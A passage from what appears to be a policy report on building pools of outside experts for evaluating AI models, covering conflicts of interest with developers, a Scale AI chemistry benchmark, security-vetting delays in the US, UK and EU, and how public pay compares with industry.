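Marius Hobbhahn is a useful test of the rule because he co-founded Apollo Research, one of the organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Article 10 doesn't clearly bar him, because OpenAI's agreement is with Apollo rather than with him. If OpenAI required him to sign a personal confidentiality agreement, he would have a contract with a developer. The Commission would then have to decide whether the agreement's terms, such as limits on what he could publish, might affect his independence.

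The declaration form requires Hobbhahn to list any work for Apollo in the past five years. He must also declare research support that Apollo has received from a developer, which arguably includes access to unreleased models. The OpenAI agreement came more than five months after his appointment. If he still has a role at Apollo, the agreement is the kind of change that members must report.

It would probably be best for Hobbhahn to stay on the panel and step aside from tasks about OpenAI. Tasks about general rules on outside evaluation are harder to handle. Apollo could gain work if the AI Office demanded more of the kind of tests Apollo runs, so Hobbhahn would have an interest in the rules even if Apollo had no developer as a client. The form covers this, since it includes ties to any organisation with an interest in the panel's field. None of this suggests that his judgement is biased.

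Panel members from other research organisations raise similar questions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) announced the appointment of its research scientist Mantas Mazeika. For someone in his position, a developer's support for the employer may matter as much as a personal contract. A simple improvement would be to ask what share of an employer's income comes from each developer. The AI Office's proposed scoring of outside evaluators covers financial independence but doesn't apply to panel members.

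### Shares and short periods of government service

US rules on equity are stricter than the EU's, and O'Brien and colleagues think this will deter people from joining a reserve. Technology companies often pay staff partly in stock that vests, or becomes fully theirs, over several years. Under federal ethics guidance, a conflict can arise as soon as the company grants the stock. An engineer can't sell unvested shares to resolve the conflict, so she would have to give them up, persuade the company to vest them early or stay away from work that could affect their value.

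O'Brien and colleagues expect people to be "loath to divest" for a brief period of service. They also warn that restrictions after service could interfere with someone's work long after she leaves, as MIT's cautious advice to its staff suggests. They base this judgement on law and interviews, and don't report how many people have refused to serve for these reasons. Their judgement is still plausible, since few people would give up several years' worth of stock to spend three weeks testing models.

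Under the proposal, reservists would be special government employees, who can accept early vesting. For regular staff, this might count as forbidden outside pay for government work. But federal criminal law still bars special government employees from participating personally and substantially in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, an outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating a job. The EU form, by contrast, has no question about job negotiations.

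Agencies can sometimes grant waivers. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest screens, which keep a person away from particular information or decisions. A screen could work in a large emergency team, where an engineer from one developer can help with another part of the response. A screen would be little use in a three-person test of her employer's model, because she would have nothing left to do.

The equity problem probably affects a pool of domain experts less than a reserve of AI engineers. Few university virologists receive stock from an AI developer, so a ban on holding it would exclude few of them from a biology pool. Consulting fees and research funding are more likely to be problems for virologists.

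Agencies could also get round these rules by using contractors, whose staff are generally exempt. An engineer hired through a company, for example, could keep her stock. Separate rules on organisational conflicts would still apply, but they mainly cover problems such as a contractor gaining an unfair advantage in later bids. A pool that uses contractors should therefore write its own limits on equity into the contracts.

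### Scale AI's chemistry test

A company that supplies a test can also have ties to developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed under a joint research agreement with the US government's testing centre. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions cover ambiguous cases, where the same process could make something useful or something dangerous. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

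Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale in June 2025. News reports at the time put the stake at 49%. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Assuming Meta still holds the stake, the US government has a chemistry test from a company partly owned by a developer whose models the government may need to judge. There is no public evidence that Scale has favoured Meta, and according to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject.

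Meta's stake could still affect the test. Scale might choose questions that suit Meta's models, or grade answers in a way that makes competitors look more dangerous. The questions might also reach Meta's engineers. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the test depends on models never having seen the questions.

A rule for individuals would handle ownership ties badly. A chemist who works at Scale might have no contract with Meta, so Article 10 wouldn't clearly bar her from the EU panel. She would declare her job at Scale, but the form has no specific question about who owns an applicant's employer. A pool should ask about owners as well as clients.

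Excluding Scale would deprive CAISSI of a useful supplier. CAISSI would do better to let Scale write questions and have people with no ties to Meta or its competitors check the marking scheme and grade the models. It could also ask chemists without such ties to write comparable questions that Scale never sees. If Meta's models did much better on Scale's questions than on the chemists' questions, while other models did equally well on both, CAISSI would have reason to investigate.

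The second set would need to be fairly large. With 60 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so only a very large advantage would be detectable. With 400, the uncertainty falls to about five points. Writing that many good questions would take a few chemists a lot of work, and CAISSI could use a pool for this.

### How many specialists a pool needs

Suppose a pool has four specialists in a field, and a task needs three of them. Suppose also that each specialist has a 30% chance of a disqualifying tie to the developer, independent of the others, and so a 70% chance of being eligible.

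The pool can fill all three places if exactly three specialists are eligible or if all four are. Any one of the four could be the person with the tie, so the chance of exactly three is 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3, or 0.4116. The chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or 0.2401. Adding these gives 0.6517, so the pool can staff the task about 65% of the time. Small changes make a large difference:

| Situation | Chance of filling all three places |
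|---|---|
| Four specialists, 30% chance of a tie | 65% |
| Five specialists, 30% chance of a tie | 84% |
| Six specialists, 30% chance of a tie | 93% |
| Four specialists, looser rule that disqualifies only 15% | 89% |
| Four specialists, stricter rule that disqualifies 50% | 31% |
| Four specialists, test comparing two developers' models, with a separate 30% chance of a tie to each | 30% |

Recruiting two more specialists therefore helps slightly more than loosening the rule so that it disqualifies half as many people. Recruiting would usually be the better choice, because the pool wouldn't have to accept ties it had good reason to reject. In a field with only four qualified people, the pool may have to loosen the rule or redesign the task. If two specialists are enough and an engineer without developer ties takes the third place, the chance of finding both specialists rises to about 92%.

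The assumption that ties are independent is the weakest part of the example. If all four specialists work at one institute, a single contract between the institute and the developer could disqualify everyone. In that extreme case the pool could staff the task 70% of the time, slightly more often than before, but adding a fifth or sixth person from the institute wouldn't help. This is another reason for a pool to recruit from different employers.

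Some members will also be busy when a task comes up. If half are free, as in the earlier example of a reserve, only 35% will be both free and untied. The pool would then need 14 specialists for at least a 90% chance of finding three, compared with nine if ties didn't matter. The 30% figure is invented, but a pool could calculate the real one from its members' declarations. The EU panel's declarations would be a good start, although they would understate how common ties are in the field, because the Commission selected members partly for their independence.

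### Whether strict rules exclude the best-informed people

Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued for strict rules in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to the Commission. They wrote that developers had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." Citing a 2024 judgment in a case about medicines, they also warned that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. The warning about court challenges is a strong point, because one badly chosen expert could waste months of enforcement work.

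ICCL is less convincing on whether enough experts without developer ties exist. Shrishak and Ryan expected the Commission to find them easily, since the EU and its member states fund excellent academics. But they also quoted Jonathan Kanter, then a senior US antitrust official, who said that truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare in many fields. If that is true of AI, public funding alone won't produce a panel without ties. They suggested considering experts with conflicts of interest for the Advisory Forum instead, where those experts could give advice but would have no part in the panel's decisions.

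Zenner, by contrast, thought some industry ties were acceptable if enough panel members had none and the panel was impartial as a group. He wrote that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models. The EU's chief scientific advisers similarly wanted pesticide authorities to use experts' knowledge "while appropriately managing any interests they may have". Their opinion is quoted in a letter by PAN Europe, a group that campaigns against pesticides.

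Balance across a group can work when 60 people vote. It offers much less protection when a rapporteur and two contributors do the work, because one expert with developer ties makes up a third of the team. A developer could also challenge that team's findings without questioning the rest of the panel. Members with ties could still join general discussions, while people without ties handled each test.

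Much of the disagreement is about employers' contracts. Many of the independent testers Zenner wanted on the panel work for organisations that need developers' permission to test. The Commission could appoint some of them because its ban applies mainly to personal contracts. If it had also excluded everyone whose employer works with a developer, it might have lost the founders of Apollo and FAR.AI. Hundreds of people still applied under the existing ban, so a ban on personal ties seems workable, at least for a panel of mostly AI researchers.

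Strict rules should exclude less expertise in biology and chemistry. A virologist learns which laboratory steps are difficult by doing them, without a developer's help. But she may learn how to test a model by working for a developer. The 12 biologists who answered questions for OpenAI now have useful experience, which a pool would lose if it excluded anyone with a developer contract in the past five years. A one-year wait, followed by recusal from tests of OpenAI's models for a few more years, would be more proportionate.

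Experts with current developer ties can still share what they know. An engineer who helped build a model could explain its unusual behaviour to the testers, answer written questions and point out errors in a draft. She shouldn't choose the test, grade the answers or vote on the conclusion, and the testers would have to consider her interest in the result when weighing what she tells them.

### Public reputation as a safeguard

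Some people think well-known experts need less supervision. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* describes how the company chooses people to assess AI answers about politics and news. The company uses no anonymous raters and calls its experts' public reputations "a structural safeguard". It considers an expert's independence self-reinforcing, because someone who has spent decades earning trust has a lot to lose by changing a judgement to please a client.

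There is some truth in Forum AI's claim that famous experts are less biased. A scientist who signs a public report has more to fear than an anonymous contractor, because colleagues may find her mistakes. Naming experts also lets outsiders check their ties to developers. But Forum AI offers no data to support the claim, and it has a commercial interest in it because it sells these experts' judgement.

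Concern for reputation protects against bias best when other people can check an expert's work. In a confidential biological test, perhaps three people see the model's answers, and the public may never learn which answers they marked leniently. Fear of exposure also can't correct a bias that an expert hasn't noticed. A pool that relied on fame would favour senior people over a younger scientist who does more laboratory work, and might overlook an excellent radiochemist who is unknown outside her field.

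Forum AI argues that companies face a conflict of interest when they test their own models, even if they act in good faith. It doesn't accept their valuable reputations as enough to let them grade themselves. That is a good reason to doubt that reputation is enough for experts with developer ties. A pool should hold a famous virologist to the same standard and have a second specialist, with no developer ties, grade a sample of the same answers without seeing her marks.

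## Can outside experts be vetted and given access in time?

Even a virologist with no ties to AI developers may wait months before she can see what an evaluator wants her to judge. How long she waits depends mostly on what the task would show her. Vetting protects classified information, developers' secrets and hazardous technical knowledge. Of these, only classified information requires a security clearance, which is a government's formal decision that a person may see it.

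### What each task would show an expert

Classified information enters an evaluation mainly through the threat model. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a particular group has tried to buy laboratory equipment, and a leak could expose how the agency found out.

A security clearance does not give an expert the right to see a developer's secrets, including the unreleased model, how it was trained and the weaknesses testers find in it. The developer will want an enforceable confidentiality agreement.

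Hazardous knowledge, such as how to fix the laboratory step that most often fails, may be neither classified nor owned by a company. It is also the hardest to protect, because experts already know much of it. A virologist who writes a question about growing a pathogen, for example, already knows the answer. But a file of 200 such questions and answers would help an attacker far more than any one of them, so it makes sense to limit who can see the whole set.

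| Task | Classified information | Developer's secrets | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a threat model | If it draws on intelligence | No | Often |
| Writing questions and marking schemes | Rarely | No | Often |
| Answering questions for a human baseline | Rarely | No | Often |
| Testing an unreleased model | Rarely | Yes | Often |
| Grading answers | Rarely | Some | Often |
| Interpreting results for a government | Sometimes | Yes | Often |
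| Advising on sample sizes and statistics | No | No | Rarely |

Most of this work therefore needs a confidentiality agreement and perhaps a background check, but no clearance, unless a government classifies the test itself. If CAISSI classified its biology questions, even the people who answered them for a baseline would need clearances, so an agency that classifies too freely worsens its own shortage of experts.

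The 2026 incidents in misconfigured external tests concerned test facilities, which the vetting of individuals does not cover.

### Clearance in the United States

An American scientist can't apply for a security clearance herself, because a federal agency or approved contractor has to sponsor her, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for government contractors. The two main levels are Secret and Top Secret, and some Top Secret work also requires access to "sensitive compartmented information", which mostly concerns intelligence. The sponsor collects her forms and fingerprints, investigators check her past, and officials then decide whether to clear her, a step called adjudication.

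Citizenship is the biggest restriction. O'Brien and colleagues expect that work in an AI crisis will often require clearances open only to US citizens, which would exclude a significant share of the AI experts living in the country. They also worry that rules on past drug use will disqualify or discourage people, especially in Silicon Valley.

In the first three months of 2026, the fastest 90% of vetting cases across the federal government took an average of 85 days for moderate-risk positions (including those needing a Secret clearance) and 148 days for high-risk positions (including those needing Top Secret), according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The targets are 40 and 75 days.

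Contractors wait longer. In September 2026, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported official averages of 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret. These averages count every case, including the slowest. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that the government-wide figures also cover a very large number of military recruits. A reservist would be a federal employee, so neither set of figures fits her exactly. But a mid-career scientist with foreign colleagues and years of travel to explain is probably closer to the contractors than to an 18-year-old recruit.

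More than half of the contractors' wait for Top Secret, 126 days, is adjudication. Hiring more investigators would do nothing to shorten that part.

All these figures need some caution. ClearedJobs.Net's *What DCSA Actually Does* cites a December 2025 Government Accountability Office review that found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate. The Performance Accountability Council's documents also disagree about the backlog. Its progress report shows about 121,000 pending investigations in the spring quarter of 2026, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows more than 152,000. Both show the backlog growing, which may lengthen the wait.

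One quicker route is a preliminary decision that lets someone start work while the investigation continues. Agencies base it on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. In the spring quarter, these decisions took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk positions and 24 for high-risk ones. About 80% of workers start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A preliminary decision doesn't allow access to classified documents, but it could be enough for a chemist who will only grade a model's answers.

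O'Brien and colleagues also propose using interim clearances more often and having agencies accept one another's clearance decisions. Within the War Department, moving a vetted person to a new organisation already takes about two days at most.

### Clearance in the United Kingdom

British applicants also need a sponsor. UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's main vetting service, lists five main levels of clearance in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2020). The two most relevant here are Security Check, for people who need regular, uncontrolled access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting, for more sensitive material.

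Nationality is less of an obstacle to clearance in the UK than in the United States. According to Security Cleared Jobs' *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, applicants for Security Check clearance don't usually need British citizenship but should normally have lived in the UK for the previous five years. A French virologist who had worked in London for six years could probably apply, whereas six years in Boston would not make her eligible for the American clearances that O'Brien and colleagues describe.

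UKSV aims to complete 85% of Security Checks within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. In December 2023 it completed 95.1% and 91.22% of routine new cases on time, according to the Cabinet Office. More recent percentages are hard to find. The minister responsible, Dan Jarvis, declined to give average times in a November 2025 parliamentary answer, the Cabinet Office's *Vetting* (2025). In another answer, the Cabinet Office's *Defence* (2026), he said that UKSV was meeting its targets but that releasing detailed figures could prejudice national security. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, publishes its average times by clearance level, so the security argument for withholding them doesn't seem very strong.

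British vetting times can also worsen quickly. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UK Security Vetting (UKSV) completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases on time in April 2022. Departments could ask for faster treatment of up to 3% of their requests, and UKSV came closer to meeting its targets on those. A pool of 50 experts might fit within that allowance at a large department, but not at a small one.

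After UKSV finishes its work, the sponsoring body still has to make its own decision. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) gives the regulator's target for this as a further 95 days. An expert it sponsored could therefore wait 190 days even if both bodies met their targets.

### Before or after the model arrives

Suppose an evaluator has a model for four weeks before its release and applies to clear a specialist on the day it arrives.

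| Route | Days needed | Result in a 28-day test |
|---|---|---|
| US Top Secret, contractor average | 243 | 215 days too late |
| US Secret, contractor average | 197 | 169 days too late |
| US Top Secret level, government-wide, fastest 90% | 148 | 120 days too late |
| US Secret level, government-wide, fastest 90% | 85 | 57 days too late |
| UK Developed Vetting, at target | 95 | 67 days too late |
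| UK Security Check, at target | 25 | 3 days left |
| US preliminary decision, high-risk position | 24 | 4 days left, without classified access |
| Transfer of an existing US clearance within the War Department | 2 | 26 days left |

A longer test would not help much. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment at OpenAI, less than half the time that Developed Vetting should take. Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average for contractors, so an agency would probably have to start the process before the developer had settled on a release date.

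A team is less likely than one person to be cleared in time, because it has to wait for its slowest member. If each of three experts has an 85% chance of finishing Developed Vetting within 95 days, and the cases are independent, the chance that all three finish in time is 61%. At the rate UKSV reached in December 2023, the chance for all three would be 76%.

Clearing people in advance avoids this problem and is the main attraction of a reserve corps. It also means clearing some people who are never called. In the earlier example, a pool needed 14 virologists to have a 90% chance of finding three who were free and had no disqualifying ties. If one in five failed to get a clearance or gave up waiting, the pool would have to recruit 18. A university consortium couldn't do this alone, because a government body or approved contractor would have to sponsor every member.

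Experts can also face delays after they are cleared. The US government now checks cleared people continuously through automated searches of records. If a search turns up a possible problem, the person may be unable to move to a new programme until officials resolve it, and ClearanceJobs reports that contractors can't get a reliable estimate of how long that will take. A pool should therefore check its members' clearance status every month or so.

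### The lighter European arrangement

Members of the EU's scientific panel can start much sooner because they sign a confidentiality declaration instead of waiting for a clearance. Article 13 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires this declaration, which the secretariat publishes. Members must also respect the duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties and follow the Commission's rules on classified and other sensitive information. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules. The regulation doesn't require a background check, though the Commission may consider "security concerns" when it chooses people for a task.

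Article 17 adds rules for documents that the Commission has demanded from a developer on the panel's behalf. Only the task's rapporteur and contributors can see them. Before they get access, the rapporteur must declare that she will use the documents only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep them confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if her answers suggest a foreseeable risk to security or confidentiality. Access is for a limited time, which the AI Office can extend if the rapporteur and contributors give good reasons.

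This last check comes after the developer has handed over the documents. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it rejects the original request, but not when it refuses access at this stage. The experts could know that the Office had the answer to their question and never find out why they couldn't read it. Requiring the Office to explain the refusal in writing and offer the documents to another panel member would fix most of this.

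The panel has 11 members from outside the European Economic Area, including American, British and Chinese nationals. Nothing in Article 17 depends on nationality, so if the Commission appoints one of them as a contributor, she can see a developer's documents on the same terms as a German colleague. The AI Office could still refuse her access on security grounds, or the Commission could appoint someone else.

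Article 13 obliges members to follow the rules on EU classified information, but neither article gives them a right to see it or specifies whether nationals of other countries may do so. Access depends on a separate Commission decision. It would help if the Commission explained what that decision means for the panel before an urgent case comes up, because one of the panel's few biosecurity specialists could turn out to be ineligible.

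The arrangement is reasonable for most of the panel's present work, which involves advice and developers' documents. It would be too weak for a test that used a member state's intelligence, because the agency that owned it would probably refuse to share it with unvetted people. Hungary's proposal for a team of evaluators with clearances would deal with such cases.

### Does vetting keep out the wrong people?

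Supporters of vetting argue that it gives experts more access. An intelligence agency won't discuss a real plot with an unvetted chemist, however good she is, and a developer can easily cite her lack of vetting as a reason to refuse her access to a model without safeguards. If a public body has already vetted her, the developer needs a stronger reason to refuse. Without vetting, outside experts might see only what developers and agencies are willing to publish.

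However, vetting narrows the pool in ways that have little to do with skill. Citizenship rules exclude many foreign scientists, and others will decide that a few days of testing a year aren't worth months of questions about their finances and friends. The delays also favour people who are already close to government. If a test starts on Monday, an official will naturally choose a cleared scientist from a national laboratory who is available within days over a better-qualified academic who won't be cleared until the summer. After a few years, the pool may consist largely of former officials and defence contractors, who have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the agencies that employ them.

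The more serious objection is that a government could use vetting to exclude its critics. This is plausible, although there seems to be no public evidence that any government has refused an AI evaluator a clearance for this reason. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days, which had no known connection with vetting but shows how quickly an association it distrusts can end an appointment. Refusing a clearance would attract less attention, because officials can cite security and decline to discuss the case.

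The Cabinet Office's *Public Appointments* (2026) explains that the UK's vetting service, UKSV, advises and the department decides, so a department can appoint someone against UKSV's advice. Sir Adrian Fulford is reviewing the system after the case of the politician Peter Mandelson, including appointments where departments may have overruled UKSV. Departments could presumably also turn down someone UKSV had no concerns about.

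Vetting makes sense for the minority of tasks that involve classified information, but it shouldn't be a condition of joining the pool. A rejected expert should get reasons, as far as security allows, and be able to appeal to someone outside the department that runs the tests. The pool could also publish how many people in each speciality applied, were refused or gave up. If it lost half its chemist applicants but hardly any engineers, someone should find out why.

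### Showing fewer people less

With tiered access, a pool can vet each expert only as much as the task requires. A statistician advising on sample size would need no vetting. A virologist reading an unreleased model's answers would sign a confidentiality agreement and pass a short background check. Only the few people working with classified intelligence would need a full clearance.

According to the British government's *National security vetting clearance levels*, people who have passed only the baseline check, which covers identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal record, can see the lowest level of government material. In exceptional cases, they can also see SECRET material under supervision if a security team agrees in writing. This exception wouldn't suit a whole testing programme, but it could allow a single expert, such as a radiochemist, to help for an afternoon.

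Paskov and colleagues suggested setting up secure rooms on developers' premises. An expert who reads a document there can't copy or forward it, but she can remember the important part. Rooms therefore work well for model weights, long transcripts and question sets, where the danger is that someone takes the whole collection, but badly for a single laboratory trick. They also take up experts' time, since a virologist who could grade answers in her office in an hour might have to spend a day travelling to the room.

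A cheaper option is to split the task so that each expert sees only part of it. Four specialists could each write 50 of a test's 200 questions without seeing the others, and one cleared biologist on the permanent staff could check the full set. Before grading, the evaluator could remove the names of the model and the developer. This would protect some of the company's secrets and make favouritism harder, though an experienced grader might recognise a model's style. In STREAM's worked example, three microbiologists regrade 192 of the test's 1,920 answers. If each answer needed only one reader, each microbiologist would see 64.

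Splitting a conversation among graders can hide a danger that comes from combining its parts. A model might give unremarkable advice on each of ten laboratory steps but connect them into a workable plan that a beginner could not have put together. Three graders who each saw only a few steps could all mark them as harmless. At least two people with the right scientific background need to read such a conversation from beginning to end, and the pool should vet them first.

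## Can a pool compete with industry pay?

Reading such a conversation from beginning to end could take a biologist a day or more, and an AI developer might pay her more for the same day. The difference in pay depends partly on whether a pool hires her for a few days or an evaluation body employs her full time. Daily fees and salaries need separate comparisons, because a salary usually comes with paid holidays and a pension, while a fee has to cover weeks without work.

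### Daily rates for outside experts

The European Commission's implementing regulation doesn't set a daily rate for the scientific panel, but refers to Article 237 of the EU's Financial Regulation, which covers outside experts. According to CINEA's *Experts*, the EU's climate and infrastructure agency hires under the same article and pays at most €450 a day. ECDC, the EU's disease-control agency, generally pays €450 too, as does the Commission when it hires people to assess grant applications. These rates suggest that the panel's is probably about €450. The EU's food safety agency pays a fixed €360 a day to the advisers described in EFSA's *Remunerated External Experts (REE)*.

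In the United States, a federal agency can't pay a consultant more per day than the top of the ordinary federal scale, excluding supplements for expensive cities, unless a law specifically allows it, according to OPM's *Expert and Consultant Pay*. The daily limit is the top annual rate divided by 2,087 hours and multiplied by eight. For 2026, the annual rate is $164,301, which works out to $78.73 an hour, or $629.84 a day.

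Most consultants start lower. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) suggests starting them at the bottom of the appropriate grade, which is $484.48 a day for the most senior grade. A manager who supplies supporting documents can offer up to 30% more to match a private salary. The US government's AI testing centre is part of NIST, so these rates presumably apply to its consultants too.

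European daily rates can be converted to dollars per hour by assuming an eight-hour day and an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. A rate of €450 a day is then €56.25 an hour, or about $65.

| Public payer | Rate per day | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| NIST consultant, lowest listed grade, starting rate | $348.56 | 44 |
| EFSA adviser | €360 | 52 |
| NIST consultant, highest grade, starting rate | $484.48 | 61 |
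| European Commission outside expert | €450 | 65 |
| NIST consultant, usual legal maximum | $629.84 | 79 |

Industry has no equivalent pay scale. Companies' offers to doctors, biologists or security specialists for writing questions or grading answers vary by job, and a high hourly rate may come with only a few hours of work. The size of the gap is uncertain because there is no good data on actual payments by speciality. An offer of $100 an hour would exceed the American maximum by 27% and the Commission's rate by more than half. At $200 an hour, a specialist would earn in two days about what the Commission would pay for six.

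The American limit also covers overtime, so the maximum hourly rate falls during the rushed periods when an evaluator most needs a consultant. A consultant who works 12 hours to finish a test before a release can't earn more than $629.84 for the day, or about $52 an hour. A second limit, equal to ten days' pay, applies to each two-week pay period, so if she works all 14 days, her average falls to about $450 a day.

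### Which members of the EU panel earn a fee

Under Article 9 of the panel's regulation, only rapporteurs and contributors on tasks the AI Office requests earn a fee. Yet in its call for applicants, the European Commission asks every member to attend meetings regularly, help prepare for them and comment on documents.

Suppose a member spends six unpaid days a year on meetings and drafts and four paid days as a contributor. At €450 per paid day, she earns €1,800 for ten days' work, or €180 a day. If the Commission never appoints her to a task, she earns nothing. Ten tasks a year with three paid places each would provide 30 places, enough for half the panel if nobody served twice.

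Some of the panel's most valuable work is unpaid, because Article 9 doesn't cover qualified alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. If three biosecurity specialists each spent five days on an alert, together they would forgo the €6,750 they could have earned if the AI Office had asked them the same question. It is less clear whether Article 9 covers work for a national authority, because the request comes from the authority and only passes through the AI Office. Article 9 doesn't mention tests that members carry out for the Commission under Article 92, and those tests would presumably need a separate contract.

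The Commission has a reasonable motive for limiting fees, since members who could start paid tasks themselves might start too many. It could prevent this by requiring, say, ten members to agree that a possible alert deserves investigation, and then paying for a fixed number of days. The fee shouldn't depend on whether the panel adopts the alert, or the investigators would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

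The EU pays more of the people involved when it seeks advice on medical devices. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1324* (2025) caps paid days by role and task complexity. For a simple opinion that takes less than three months, a rapporteur can claim three days and a reviewer half a day. For work lasting more than a year, the limits are 21 days for a rapporteur and four for a reviewer. The EU also pays chairs and advisers with a specific task. Under a similar rule, an AI panel would pay a member for checking a colleague's draft on pathogens. But with fixed limits, a rapporteur who needs six days for a task capped at three effectively earns half the daily rate.

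Hundreds of people applied to join the AI panel after the Commission had published the terms, so the terms didn't stop people from joining, but the applications are weaker evidence of how much time members will give. A professor whose university counts panel work as part of her job loses little by spending a day on a draft, while a self-employed security consultant loses a day's fees. So salaried academics will probably do most of the unpaid work, and practitioners will probably skip some of it or wait for a paid task.

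### Salaries for full-time evaluators

The American testing centre's job notices, issued while it was still called CAISI, show what it offered full-time staff. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 a year for an AI research scientist. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist*, which closed in February 2026, offered up to $197,200 to assess how attackers could use AI models. Outside CAISI, NIST advertised a genome-editing post at almost the same starting salary, with a maximum about 5% lower than for the cyber post.

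The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. It doesn't give the cap in dollars, but the top of CAISI's 2026 pay range is a reasonable stand-in.

| Full-time post in the United States | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| NIST genome-editing scientist, 2026 | $121,785 to $187,093 |
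| CAISI AI research scientist, December 2025 | $120,579 to $195,200 |
| CAISI senior cyber specialist, February 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| New PhD at an AI company, estimated | About $394,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company, estimated | About $986,000 or more |

The two company figures are total compensation, which can include shares, so they overstate the difference in cash. The Federation of American Scientists also has a reason to stress the gap, because it uses the figures to argue for a laboratory outside the civil service. Even if the figure for a new PhD were cut by a third, it would still be about a third above the top of CAISI's range. Both figures are for AI researchers, and a biologist's pay at a developer may be quite different. They also can't be used to measure how far UK AISI's pay falls behind, because UK AISI recruits in a different labour market.

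Short-term specialists are poorly paid even by government standards. Someone at the top of CAISI's pay range earns about $94 an hour, using the same 2,087-hour conversion. A consultant at the legal maximum earns $79 an hour, and gets no paid holidays or leave if she works intermittently. An agency that wants to hire a leading virologist for a week may therefore have to offer her less per hour than it pays some of its own staff.

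Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts needed to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", which he said would require more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A tour of duty is a much larger commitment than pool membership, because the expert leaves her job and accepts government pay for the whole period.

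NIST's testing centre already uses a hiring power reserved for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". NIST has invoked it in notices for cyber specialists and for people to evaluate biological AI models. A third notice, for a member of technical staff to assess advanced models, shows that the power lets NIST hire without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans, and extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition.

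This speeds up hiring without raising the salary, and the shortage may partly reflect what NIST offers. Eligibility rules are another obstacle. The notice for technical staff requires IT-related experience and doesn't accept education as a qualification, though the work includes helping to assess biological and chemical risks. A virologist who had never worked with software might not qualify at any salary.

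### Whether developers can always outbid a pool

There is a strong case that a pool cannot compete with industry pay. A developer that wants five specialists for ten days could offer each $5,000 a day and spend $250,000, a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. If someone hesitates, it can raise its offer the same day, whereas a public agency has to stay within a legal limit on pay. The developer and the agency also want the same people in the same weeks, because both are testing the model before its release.

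When a developer hires an expert from the pool, the pool loses her time, and the fee also gives her a conflict of interest. A developer could weaken a small pool this way without intending to, just by hiring many experts for its own safety tests.

Supporters of a pool reply that it needs only a few days of an expert's year and doesn't have to match career earnings. A senior researcher who could earn $986,000 a year would give up nearly $1.6 million by spending two years at the top of CAISI's pay range. If she instead took ten days' unpaid leave a year to work for the pool at the maximum consultant rate, she would give up about $31,500 a year. A university virologist who kept her salary while working for the pool would lose nothing, and the fee would be extra income if her university let her keep it.

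This is a good answer to the claim that government can't compete with industry careers, but a weaker one when a developer also wants only a few days of an expert's time. A virologist with ten free days can sell them to either the developer or the pool, and can compare the two fees directly. The pool would have to offer something the developer can't, or something she values more than the difference in pay.

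### What besides money might attract experts

Freedom to publish has the best evidence, though the evidence isn't strong. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts, despite drastically lower salaries, for more freedom in their research. If so, some people will give up a lot of money for that freedom. But a university post also brings students and often job security, and the claim is about AI researchers choosing a career. A biologist deciding whether to spend a week on a confidential test might get no publication from it. A pool could help by agreeing beforehand which parts she may publish, such as the statistical method or an overall score.

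Public influence seems to attract applicants to the EU panel. *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, a post encouraging applications, lists visibility and policy experience as benefits and mentions that members can continue their own research. This shows what one recruiter expected to attract experts, and the large number of applicants is consistent with that expectation. But an expert gains most of the visibility when the Commission publishes her name, whether or not she later does much work. Influence is a better incentive if the AI Office tells members how it used their advice.

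A biosecurity researcher who studies what models can do would be interested in early access to one, especially if the pool let her design part of the test. That access is less valuable to her if a confidentiality agreement prevents her from using what she learned. Developers can also offer access, often to more models and for longer, so early access gives a pool little advantage over them.

Releasing academics from teaching would make it easier for them to get leave. A lecturer who has to teach on the day of the test needs a colleague to take her class more than she needs an extra €450. For university scientists, this release is probably worth more than a moderate increase in the fee.

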